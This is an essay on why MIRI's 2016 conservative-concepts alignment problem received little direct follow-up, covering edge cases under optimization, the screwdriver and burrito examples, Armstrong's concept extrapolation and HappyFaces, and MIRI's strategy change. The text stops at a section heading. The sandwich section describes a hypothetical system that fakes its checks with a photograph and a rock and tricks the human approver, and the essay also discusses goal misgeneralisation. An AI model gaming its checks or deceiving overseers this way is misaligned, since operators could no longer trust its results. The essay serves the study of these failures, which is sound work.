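# Why the conservative concepts problem received little direct follow-up research

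## What the conservative concepts problem asked for

The conservative concepts problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. The problem is how to train a system on a category such as "screwdriver" or "burrito" so that the learned category includes new, ordinary examples and excludes strange ones. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* posed it in 2016 as one of eight research problems. The paper's four authors, including Taylor and Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Little published work has since addressed the problem under that name. Several explanations are possible, and it is hard to judge between them without knowing fairly exactly what the paper asked for.

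### How a search finds edge cases

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Training adjusts it on labelled examples until its answers match the labels, which in effect draws a boundary between, say, screwdrivers and everything else. Many different boundaries will separate the same examples, and training tends to settle on a simple one, which may have little to do with what the trainers had in mind. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that sorted microscope slides of bugs by type with remarkable accuracy. It was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied from day to day, and the laboratory had made the slides for different types on different days.

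A bubble rule does no harm as long as every new slide comes from the same batches. Problems start when designers use a classifier as a target, so that a system making something looks for the object the classifier scores highest. The system then searches everything it could produce, most of which is nothing like the training set. If the classifier's boundary is wrong somewhere in that range, and the wrongly admitted objects score well or are easy to make, the search will tend to find one of them. Such an object is an edge case, an instance that formally satisfies the learned concept but is unlike the examples in ways people care about.

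Taylor explained this to a general audience in a 2016 talk, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She noted that a minuscule, gigantic or toxic sandwich technically counts as a sandwich but isn't much use as lunch. Her example from real systems came from Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, who made a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture that a classifier had correctly labelled a panda with 57% confidence. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

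How bad this gets depends on how hard the system searches. Optimization pressure is the usual name for the strength of a search for the option that scores highest on some criterion. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the idea a mathematical form. They start from a probability distribution p over states of the world, a scoring function g and a number k for optimizing power. At k = 0 the distribution stays as it was. As k rises the average score never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers on states that score close to the maximum. One rule that behaves this way is

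$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}$$

Their example is a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches and two trains are approaching. People value the four outcomes at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train makes a needless turn) and 0 (both turn and crash). The system's learned values match on the first three outcomes but put the crash at 1.0. Starting from equal odds on all four, the formula gives the crash a probability of 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50. The search gets stronger as k rises, while the error stays the same size. This is an existence result, so it doesn't establish how often real training would produce such an error. But Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, one misjudged state is enough to make this kind of failure possible.

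The railway example simply assumes the error. Taylor and colleagues open their section on conservative concepts with a remark by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that gives a reason to expect bad solutions at strange extremes in particular. Russell wrote in 2014 that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizing system will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution.

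Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes and people want more of each, but the robot's objective includes only J < L of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a floor below which it cannot go. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, and raise its score, so the optimization would not have settled.

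Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the theorem alone does not imply a disastrous outcome, and they need further conditions to guarantee a loss. The theorem also covers only objectives that leave out attributes. Cross and colleagues report a 2026 criticism by Neth that objectives that include every attribute in simplified form deserve study too. A learned concept could have either flaw. For example, a learned concept of "screwdriver" might ignore size or represent it too crudely.

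A conservative concept would have to exclude the strange cases without anyone listing them first. *Edge instantiation*, an article on Arbital, a website that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing about alignment, gives a reason to doubt that forbidding each bad case once somebody has thought of it would work. In its example, an agent whose task is to fill a cauldron floods the building, so its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It then builds other agents, which build more agents, which flood the building. When one extreme is forbidden, the highest-scoring option left is likely to be another extreme.

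### Neither the simplest concept nor the smallest

The agenda's example is a system that has to make screwdrivers. Its operators show it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other things. In the easiest version, these examples are detailed 3D scans. The operators want a fairly average screwdriver, but the system may produce an extremely tiny one, because tiny screwdrivers are cheaper and easier to make and the learned concept doesn't rule them out.

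Taylor and colleagues wanted the system to learn a concept that admits new ordinary instances and excludes atypical ones. The simplest concept that fits the data is too broad. Learning it is roughly what produced the tiny screwdriver, since a short description of "screwdriver" admits many odd objects. The smallest concept that fits the data is too narrow, because it contains only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers. The system cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it cannot make a screwdriver at all.

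Yudkowsky's own account, *Conservative concept boundary* on Arbital, illustrates the same trade-off with numbers. Someone thinks of a numerical concept and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. Four candidate rules fit all seven answers.

| Rule | Numbers it admits | Character |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | Simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | Simple and conservative |
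| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | Slightly less simple, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | Conservative, not simple |

The first rule includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which are odd but otherwise nothing like 3 or 19, while the last includes no new numbers. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the boundary should therefore be simple and count as few things as possible as positive instances. These two goals conflict, and he does not specify how much weight each should get.

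His smiling-face example comes from an older argument. Bill Hibbard, an early writer on AI safety, had suggested training AI systems on smiling human faces so that they would learn to make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. By Russell's reasoning, a system that maximizes the number of smiles will shrink each one as far as it can to make room for more. Arbital stresses that this is worse than ordinary ambiguity, because the highest-scoring object tends to be weird, while an object picked at random from everything that fits an ambiguous instruction might well be normal.

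Hibbard was not persuaded. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky quotes his reply that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will recognize human expressions better than we do, and molecular smiley faces will not fool it. Hibbard has a point, since a capable system surely could tell a molecule from a person. But it could still give both the same label. If no training example showed a molecular smile and marked it as wrong, a rule that counts both molecular and human smiles as smiles fits the data perfectly.

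With a conservative concept, the goal might cover only smiles on the faces of actual humans who are feeling pleasure. Yudkowsky claimed that this would come much closer to the intention, and that conservatism could be one safety component among several. He did not think it made the proposal safe, because the system might still give people heroin, an existing drug that produces smiles.

In Yudkowsky's most practical example, an AI system has to make a burrito that is really a burrito and safe to eat. Its operators show it five burritos and five other things. None of the other things contains botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule separating the two groups would not exclude poisonous burritos. The operators could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the negative examples, but the system might still allow ricin, and after a ricin example it might still allow radioactive iodine. With this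 approach, someone has to think of each danger beforehand. Yudkowsky hoped to rely partly on the positive examples instead. All five burritos are free of poison and every other defect nobody thought to mention, so a narrow rule based on them might exclude those defects without anyone naming them. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that differs from the five in its exact molecules.

In MIRI's talk, Taylor said that a conservative system may reject some perfectly good sandwiches, but she considered this mistake less risky than accepting a toxic one.

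### Burritos and pictures of burritos

The boundary described so far encloses objects, but a learning system receives camera images and other sensor readings. A wholesome burrito and a poisoned one can look identical, so no boundary around images, however tight, can include one and exclude the other. Arbital therefore draws the boundary around the causes of the sensory data, as represented in the system's model of the world.

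The agenda treats this as a separate problem. In its example, a system is meant to put a sandwich in a room, and a camera, a scale and a human observer check the result. The system could produce the same readings by holding a printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, putting a rock of the right weight on the scale and tricking the observer into pressing the approval button. The real and faked situations would lead to different later observations, since moving the camera would expose the photograph. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a system which represents situations by the future observations they lead to might learn to tell the two apart. The screwdriver example sets this difficulty aside by using 3D scans, which already describe the objects themselves.

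Conservative planning extends the idea from the product to how a system makes it. To make a burrito, the system would prefer buying ingredients and cooking them to building a nanomachine that assembles one, because people normally make burritos by cooking. When an unusual step looks better on other grounds, the system could flag it for the user to check.

### The agenda and its suggested lines of work

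Conservative concepts is fifth on the list of eight problems:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: detecting cases whose correct label the training data leave undetermined, and asking a person.
2. Robust human imitation: training systems to imitate people doing complex and difficult tasks.
3. Informed oversight: training a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance accurately.
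4. Generalizable environmental goals: making a system pursue goals about the world instead of goals about its sensor readings.
5. Conservative concepts: training a classifier to form useful concepts that exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases.
6. Impact measures: finding penalties that lead a system to reach its goal with minimal side effects.
7. Mild optimization: designing systems that stop once they have achieved a goal pretty well.
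8. Averting instrumental incentives: designing systems that lack the default incentives to deceive their operators or compete for resources.

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" grouped conservative concepts with impact measures and mild optimization, as work that would help advanced systems fail gracefully. Of the paper's eight problems, it was the only one that Taylor assigned to edge cases in her talk.

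Taylor and colleagues first considered approaching the problem with generative adversarial modelling, in which one system makes objects and another tries to tell them from the real examples. They worried that spotting a difference can be much easier than avoiding one. A system that lacked the exact shades of paint used on the training screwdrivers would fail the comparison every time, even if it made a sensible screwdriver.

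They then proposed dimensionality reduction, which compresses each example into a few important features. A generative model, which produces new examples, would then make objects that match the training set on those features but can differ in others, such as the shade of paint. They paired this with anomaly detection, which flags inputs that do not resemble the rest of the data, and suggested that researchers combine these existing techniques, test where the combination fails and modify it. They hoped this work would also clarify what a good conservative concept is, as they were unsure whether these concepts form a natural kind.

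Their other proposal was to use inductive ambiguity identification and define the conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances. One framework they discuss for finding ambiguity is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, answers only when all of them agree, and otherwise asks for a label. In the number example, if the surviving hypotheses are the first three rules in the table, 7 is unambiguously positive because all three include it. The number 9 is ambiguous because it is odd but not prime, and −1 is ambiguous too. The conservative concept is then the primes from 3 to 19. If the learner also considers the fourth rule, the bare list, only 3, 5, 13 and 19 remain unambiguously positive, so the width of the concept depends on which hypotheses the learner starts with.

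## What follow-up there was

MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a blog post of 27 July, made the agenda public. Judging whether researchers then neglected its fifth problem, conservative concepts, requires a rule for what counts as work on it. A fairly generous rule is to count as direct follow-up anything published after that date that is about the problem and either uses that name or refers explicitly to one of its sources: the agenda itself, Yudkowsky's Arbital article or a technical post by Taylor. Forum posts count, since a lot of alignment research never appears anywhere else. Passing mentions do not count, and neither do summaries such as Taylor's talk, which MIRI wrote up in February 2017.

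One piece of work clearly meets this standard, Stuart Armstrong's June 2017 post "The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples." Armstrong was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later co-founded Aligned AI.

Four posts and comments on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers publish, link to Taylor's post, *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. One is Armstrong's post. Two are comments from July and December 2015, so Taylor wrote her post at least a year before the agenda, and it is a source for the problem rather than a follow-up to it. The fourth is "Goodhart Ethology", a September 2021 post mainly about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people make it a target.

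A list of forum links would miss a conference paper that cited the agenda. Searches for papers that match a description of the problem mostly find work on related questions. The count could easily be off by one or two papers, but a whole literature is unlikely to be missing from it.

Citation totals would not show how much follow-up the conservative concepts problem received. A paper may cite the agenda for any of its eight problems, or only for the general idea that alignment is difficult. The total for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the obvious comparison, which Amodei and colleagues published the same year, has the same drawback. For example, *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about a video game, cites "Concrete Problems", but a total would not show which of the problems it was about. Taylor and colleagues also wrote that they spent less time on areas with existing research programmes and more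 on entirely new directions, so their paper probably started with fewer interested readers than "Concrete Problems". And a database of academic citations could easily miss the one direct follow-up, because it is a forum post.

### Mentions before and after the agenda

People were discussing the problem before it had this name. In *My new paper*, Kaj Sotala announced a paper on concept learning for a 2015 workshop on AI and ethics. He suggested that an AI might learn concepts similar to ours if it formed them by similar rules, and he hoped to help start a new subfield.

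In December 2015, the post *Communicating concepts in value learning* proposed that an AI system could learn a concept by finding clusters of similar things. A commenter objected with the burrito problem. Suppose the system sees millions of good burritos, and millions of bad burritos and other objects. People or nature can already make all of these, but a system with superhuman engineering skill could make far more kinds of things. A burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside would resemble the good burritos more than the bad examples, because neither group contains such robots and it matches the good ones in every other respect. The commenter linked to Taylor's post as an attempt to deal with this.

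The original poster replied that unsupervised feature learning, in which a system works out for itself which features best describe its data, was aimed at almost exactly this problem. But the poster was not sure that a system would learn a feature for "safe for humans" from a million scans of burritos alone, and would trust the system more if it could also observe what happens when people eat them. A similar disagreement took place on Arbital, where one participant doubted that conservative concepts needed any explicit work.

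Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2022. As part of a work of fiction, he wrote a list of principles for corrigibility, which is roughly the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a forum post, reproduces the list. The premise is that a civilization might one day have to build a powerful but limited system, "the Thing", in a hurry.

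Conservatism is one of more than a dozen principles on the list. If an ordinary banana will solve a problem, the Thing should use it instead of a specially engineered one. It should likewise choose a solution that is unsurprising relative to its probability distribution at each smaller step in its reasoning, but not the least surprising one, because something at that extreme may be weird in other ways.

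This principle is mostly about choosing solutions, like the conservative planning in Yudkowsky's older article. A conservative boundary is closer to another entry, "whitelisting", under which every part of the system that draws a boundary should work by ruling things in instead of ruling things out. Neither entry comes with a method, so the list restates the idea and does not count as follow-up work. It does show that Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the agenda, still wanted conservatism six years later. When he invited readers to write rival lists, he also claimed that, as far as he knew, he had invented all but two principles of this kind. If he was right, conservatism had very few other advocates to begin with.

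### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong produced the nearest thing to a later research programme. In 2020 he published a post on what he called model splintering, which happens when the features or concepts a model relies on shift as the world changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored, briefly introduces the ideas that followed from it. Concept extrapolation is the ability to safely extend a concept, feature or goal from the narrow training context in which it was defined to a more general one. Franklin and colleagues argue that an aligned AI system would need this ability.

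Aligned AI gives the example of a medicine-prescribing system that was trained only on adults and now has a baby as its patient. The company wanted such a system to detect that its training data may not determine what to do, work out which different goals would fit the data, and ask a person to choose between them.

A conservative concept of "patient" would probably exclude the baby. Both approaches start by recognising that the examples do not cover the new case, but a conservative system then stays close to its examples, while an extrapolating system tries to move beyond them correctly. It is unclear whether Armstrong thought of concept extrapolation as a continuation of his burrito post.

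Armstrong discussed the programme in a September 2022 AXRP interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The basic idea was still open to doubt then. Judging by the timestamps, the longest part of the interview, about 37 minutes, was about whether concept extrapolation is possible at all.

### The HappyFaces benchmark

By the time of that interview, Aligned AI had released a test called HappyFaces. It consists of pictures of faces, some smiling and some not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled training pictures, the smiling faces always have "HAPPY" written on them and the others always have "SAD". The labels therefore don't determine whether a classifier should recognise the expression or read the word.

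The algorithm also receives unlabelled pictures with all four combinations of face and word. It has to produce two classifiers from these, one for the expression and one for the text. A person then only has to say which of the two was intended.

| Picture | In the labelled data? | Expression classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | Yes | Happy | Happy |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | Yes | Sad | Sad |
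| Smiling, "SAD" | No | Happy | Sad |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | No | Sad | Happy |

Aligned AI called the last two kinds "cross type" pictures and called their share of the unlabelled data the mix rate. The task gets harder as the mix rate falls, because the algorithm has fewer pictures in which the face and the word don't match. The benchmark scores a method on the lowest mix rate at which its performance exceeds 0.9 and on its average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

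Aligned AI's best reported results were a performance of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903. It obtained them with its own methods, which it had not yet published, and compared them with DivDis, an existing algorithm that tends to do best at a mix rate of around 50%. These scores are less impressive than they look because, as the company warned, an algorithm can reach 0.75 by mostly random behaviour. For example, two classifiers that both read the word would always be right about the text and right about the expression half the time, for an average of 0.75.

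One commenter doubted that HappyFaces was about unfamiliar inputs and thought it looked more like ordinary clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and pair each of them with one of the remaining groups, in both possible ways. The commenter didn't expect this simple method to win, but thought a specialised clustering algorithm might do well. Another commenter pointed to a similar existing dataset, Waterbirds, in which the type of bird usually matches the background, but not always as face and word do in HappyFaces' labelled data.

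HappyFaces is closer to the conservative concepts problem than its stated purpose suggests. The agenda proposed the unambiguously positive instances as a conservative concept. In HappyFaces, these are the pictures that both classifiers label happy, which are the smiling faces marked "HAPPY". An algorithm that does well on the benchmark therefore produces a conservative concept almost as a by-product.

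The HappyFaces benchmark only tests how an algorithm classifies existing pictures. It doesn't involve searching for the picture that scores highest, so no optimization pressure brings out edge cases. A molecular smile with the word "HAPPY" next to it might satisfy both classifiers, and the benchmark would never reveal this. The algorithm has to find one ambiguity that the benchmark's designers planted, while the agenda was about ambiguities that nobody has thought of.

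### From CoinRun to value generalisation

Aligned AI next studied agents that play the video game CoinRun, where they get a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "go to the right" and "get the coin" earn the same rewards. Ordinary agents learn the simpler rule, "go to the right". When the coin is somewhere else, they still run to the right and pick it up only by accident. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays capable in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

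The company's algorithm, ACE, explored levels with the coin in random places and received no reward information there. Fortune (2023) reported that ACE detects differences from its training data, forms two hypotheses about its objective and tests which better explains the new data. It needed 50 examples with the coin in different locations before it learned to get the coin. *CoinRun* concludes by calling success in one test environment "a good start" and suggests that ACE could scale to a full solution, which is a large step from one game with two candidate goals.

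By 2026 Armstrong was presenting the work under a new name, value generalisation, and was looking for people and funding. *Value generalisation 2* (Armstrong, 2026) separates three approaches to unfamiliar situations. In naive generalisation, a system just applies the categories it already has. In guided generalisation, people keep correcting it. In explicit generalisation, which Armstrong wants to build, the system itself has learned how to extend its concepts robustly.

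He breaks the human version of this skill into roughly three steps. People first notice that a situation does not fit what they know, then pick out the concepts that matter, and then weigh them to reach a verdict. Ordinary classifiers fail at the first step. His example is a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, much like the one that sorted bugs by the bubbles in their slides. So in his view, about four years later, standard classifiers still lacked the ability that HappyFaces was meant to encourage. He considers the first step valuable even without the others, since a system that notices it is in an unfamiliar situation can stop or ask a person. This step is the part of his programme that most resembles a conservative concept.

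Armstrong thinks that language models are good at the third step but need someone else to do the second. He tested this on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, with a variation on an old story in which Plato supposedly defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in reply. In Armstrong's version, Diogenes held up a small, pale fellow and argued that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model recognized the similarity to the old story but insisted that the fellow was human, and did not raise the possibility that he was a chicken.

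A commenter replied that the test shows little about generalisation, because the model was given so little information. By the commenter's estimate, a phrase such as "a featherless biped" contains about 83 bits, far less than a person gets from looking at a chicken. This seems a fair criticism of the test, although Armstrong's point was partly that a model should recognise when a description leaves too much out. He accepted that a trained scene describer could fix this example, but expected the combined system to fail somewhere else. He also conceded that both sides can see the evidence as strong confirmation of their views.

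Armstrong acknowledges a risk that conservative concepts don't have to the same degree. He thinks it is probably impossible to build a system that generalises only values, because the same ability would also make it better at understanding and acting on the world, so he wants the research to happen early, while models are weaker. On 31 August, Armstrong (2026) wrote in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* that the plan would take either a research programme or a commercial entity. He leaned towards a company because he expects people to ignore alignment methods that exist only in academic papers, or to take just the parts that increase capabilities. About four years after HappyFaces, he was still trying to assemble a research team for value generalisation, the problem most closely related to conservative concepts.

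### Similar words, different problems

Several other papers use the agenda's vocabulary for something else. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) studies systems that infer what people want from their behavior. It shows that such a system can systematically misjudge a person's values if it ignores the concepts the person is using, and proposes inferring both together. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that humans and machines need to share concepts before they can share values. There is some overlap with the agenda, since a machine that fully shared our concept of a screwdriver would presumably reject the tiny ones. But this work aims to match human concepts, while a conservative concept is deliberately narrower.

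*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests four models on 91 edge cases, meaning situations where values conflict, the people affected disagree, or it is unclear what is true. A toxic burrito is not an edge case in this sense, because everyone agrees that it shouldn't be eaten.

The word "conservative" is also a poor guide to follow-up work. Researchers on impact measures use "conservative agency" to mean acting without large side effects, and Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent is conservative in how it acts under uncertainty. Neither project is about where to draw the boundary of a learned category.

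### Surveys and the Arbital archive

An active line of research would normally appear in surveys of the field, but conservative concepts is not among the active research agendas in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, one of the broadest. The review covers the year to 30 November 2025. Its compilers processed every arXiv paper on alignment and every Alignment Forum post from that period, and included about 700 links. The review lists four pieces of work under mild optimisation, the agenda's seventh problem, and ten under natural abstractions, a theory of how systems learn concepts.

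This is decent evidence about 2025, but not direct evidence about the eight years before. The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they admit they mostly capture work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. A reader also reported that one entry contained titles a language model seemed to have made up. Mistakes like that affect individual entries, though, and are unlikely to have hidden a whole research area.

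The fullest description of the problem, on Arbital, also became harder to access. Work on the site stopped in 2017, and in later years its pages loaded slowly or not at all. On 20 February 2025, the LessWrong developer RobertM and three colleagues announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that they had moved its public pages to the forum with MIRI's help.

The same day, LessWrong published a reading list called *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. Its introduction suggests that most of Arbital's content never got the readers it deserved, perhaps because the site did not take off. The list's 38 entries include edge instantiation, low impact and mild optimization, but not conservative concepts. The LessWrong team chose the pages based on their own taste and feedback from paid test readers, and neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection.

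It is hard to tell whether Arbital's decline affected research on the problem. A mirror site had carried the Arbital article on conservative concepts for years, and anyone who read the 2016 agenda would have found the problem there. Arbital also hosted the articles on low impact and mild optimization, so its closure alone cannot explain why conservative concepts would fare worse than those two topics.

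## Explanation one: the institute that posed the problem moved on

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that MIRI stopped working on conservative concepts and nobody else had started. MIRI's documents confirm that it stopped, but they also suggest that it had done very little on the problem before then, so its departure matters less than it might seem to.

### Half of a small team

MIRI (2016) announced the programme on 4 May, in *A New MIRI Research Program with a Machine Learning Focus*. Half of its team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would spend most of their time on the programme for at least a year. Conservative concepts was already one of the eight problems.

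When the full paper came out in July, MIRI repeated that about half of its research time would go to the new agenda. MIRI had only six researchers at the end of 2015, so this meant about three people for eight problems. Ryan Carey, a data scientist, joined them in September as an assistant. The other researchers continued with agent foundations, MIRI's older mathematical research on how idealized agents reason, decide and model a world that contains them.

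Most of the new agenda fell under two of MIRI's broad research headings, error tolerance (building systems whose flaws people can survive and correct) and value specification (giving systems the right goals). Conservative concepts belonged to error tolerance. In MIRI's August 2016 strategy update, executive director Nate Soares expected modest progress under both headings by the end of the year.

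Progress was slower than that. In MIRI's *2016 in Review* (2017), its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, rated it "limited" for error tolerance and "weak-to-modest" for value specification. He explained that the work was still very preliminary and that researchers had spent a lot of the year writing up results and proposals. Soares considered the time spent on write-ups one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016.

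None of Bourgon's examples of work under the two headings was about conservative concepts. They included a post on problems with one way of making an AI system indifferent to correction, criticism of another group's approach to corrigibility, and an analysis of how errors might spread among people who consult one another. MIRI also held three workshops on the agenda that year. One focused on environmental goals, impact measures and mild optimization, according to a MIRI newsletter from around September. These examples and workshop topics are not a full record, but the conservative concepts problem seems to have been a low priority even while the agenda was MIRI's newest project.

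### The change of strategy in 2017

In April 2017, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* announced a change of direction. Senior staff now thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about as well as people across most subjects, might arrive sooner than they had assumed. They pointed to growing investment and to AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. They did not agree on a date, and still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035.

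MIRI planned to spend the year on new, exploratory research and to keep it private until at least late 2017. It wanted to avoid accidentally helping others build AGI sooner, and to spare its researchers from weighing that danger with every new result.

Soares also scored MIRI's public research from 1 ("limited progress") to 5 ("sizable progress").

| Research area | 2015 | 2016, predicted | 2016, actual | 2017, predicted |
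|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The top score for 2016 went mainly to logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A small institute with one line of research rated 5 and another rated 1 has an obvious reason to move people from the second to the first.

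The 1s for 2017 do not show, however, that MIRI had decided to give up. Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, also got a 1, and the year before it had been forecast a 1 but scored a 4. Soares based his forecasts both on how many hours MIRI was putting into public work in each area and on how easy he thought progress would be. Each score reflects the largest result under a broad heading, so conservative concepts have no separate score.

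MIRI had designed the agenda for a world in which AGI arrives fairly soon and resembles existing machine learning. Slides for a MIRI workshop in August 2016 list among the agenda's assumptions that AGI might come soon. The shorter timelines therefore do not explain why MIRI dropped the agenda and, if anything, should have made it more important.

In October 2016, in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, Soares described MIRI as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without methods more theoretically principled than existing machine learning. This pessimism may also help explain the decision. Someone who thinks that AGI is close, and that systems built in the usual way will be very hard to align, has good reason to look for another way to build them. MIRI later did so, but it did not give this as its reason for leaving the 2016 agenda, so the connection is only an inference.

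In its review of 2017, published in late 2018, MIRI wrote that it had reduced its focus on the agenda because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. MIRI still considered the problems highly important and said it revisited them regularly.

According to the same review, the agenda's researchers moved on, "on good terms", to other projects. Their departure caused the largest deviation from MIRI's 2017 budget. MIRI had expected to spend about $2.25 million that year and spent just under $2.1 million. Since the departure saved money, the researchers had presumably left MIRI's payroll as well as the agenda.

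MIRI had enough money to continue the work. It raised over $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as the year before. It also hired at least five research staff, but did not announce that any of them would take over the agenda.

By then Scott Garrabrant, the main inventor of logical induction, had reorganised agent foundations into four new topics, and MIRI rated its progress on those. Error tolerance and value specification were no longer headings. Some related work, such as Carey's paper on corrigibility, now came under "robust delegation", but MIRI listed nothing on conservative concepts.

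### Taylor's reasons

Of the agenda's four authors, only Taylor, who led it, seems to have explained in public why she stopped working on it. In 2017 she published a personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is MIRI's abbreviation for the paper's title). She made clear that she was speaking only for herself, and LaVictoire and Critch may have had different reasons for moving on.

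Taylor's main reason was that the problems were very difficult. She had picked them because they seemed important and a solution seemed plausible. Typically, an existing approach had a known flaw, and there was a vague sense that something better must be possible, for instance because people manage it. Researchers in agent foundations had started with much stronger intuitions. Even before logical induction, they could reasonably suspect that some method would handle many problems of logical uncertainty in the limit. Taylor came to believe that strong intuitions like this are a better guide to what to work on.

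Another reason was that she preferred theory to experiments, and the agenda's problems turned out to be hard to study by theory alone.

The only concrete work Taylor reported was on inductive ambiguity identification, which she had done with Carey's help and partly written up in forum posts. Looking back, she thought this line of work was probably a dead end, although she wasn't highly confident. The agenda had suggested using ambiguity identification to define conservative concepts, so if she was right, one of its two proposed routes to a solution had become much less promising within about a year.

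Taylor also admitted that, although she was officially the lead, she had mostly done other things. Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction. In November and December she thought about why Yudkowsky disagreed with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. She then turned to a problem about dangerous forms of induction, and later to strategy and how groups form beliefs. She thought this had mostly been the right choice, because she expected the other work to be more valuable, but acknowledged that it had made the official story somewhat misleading.

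Taylor's account makes it harder to treat MIRI's departure as a wholly separate cause. If researchers left because the problems were too hard, the departure was partly a result of that difficulty. But if the agenda's lead was mostly busy elsewhere, the agenda got much less than half of MIRI's effort, and she can hardly have tested all eight problems thoroughly. Taylor did not mention conservative concepts by name, so she may have tried that problem and got stuck, but it is just as possible that she never got round to it.

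### The software programme

After trying machine learning for a year, MIRI pursued two lines of research. One was an expanded version of its agent foundations work, which Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski presented as the study of embedded agency. It asks how a system can reason well when it is a small part of the world it is reasoning about. The other was a new programme that relied on writing software, which MIRI regarded as a way to attack the same confusions from new angles.

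Nate Soares described the programme in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (November 2018). The programme grew out of ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor about three years earlier, before the 2016 agenda existed, so the programme was not a renamed continuation of that agenda.

Soares did not publish technical details, but he named three broad themes:

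- Finding new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections. MIRI wanted these foundations to make systems transparent and easier to align from the start.
- Working out which parts of thinking a machine could carry out in a way that people can follow, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI.
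- Experimenting with some specific alignment problems that were deeper than the ones researchers had previously tried out in software.

Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who worked on undisclosed projects, described his work in similarly general terms in a 2019 question-and-answer thread, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. He said his technical work was mostly thinking about mathematics and implementing things.

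Conservative concepts could conceivably belong to the third theme. Soares also wrote that some at MIRI hoped the work would eventually help with all the basic alignment issues, meaning whatever it takes to make an AGI system carry out limited tasks safely. Conservative concepts was meant for systems with limited tasks, such as making one safe burrito.

Most of what Soares wrote, however, suggests that a substantial hidden project on conservative concepts was unlikely. MIRI's aim was to become less confused about basic ideas such as optimization, which he contrasted with making existing systems more robust. He added that MIRI's new algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats from other pictures any time soon. A conservative concept is a kind of classifier, so researchers who were nowhere near classifying ordinary objects were probably not working on how to classify them conservatively.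 Somebody might still have studied a toy version, such as Yudkowsky's puzzle about odd and prime numbers.

### Research that stayed private

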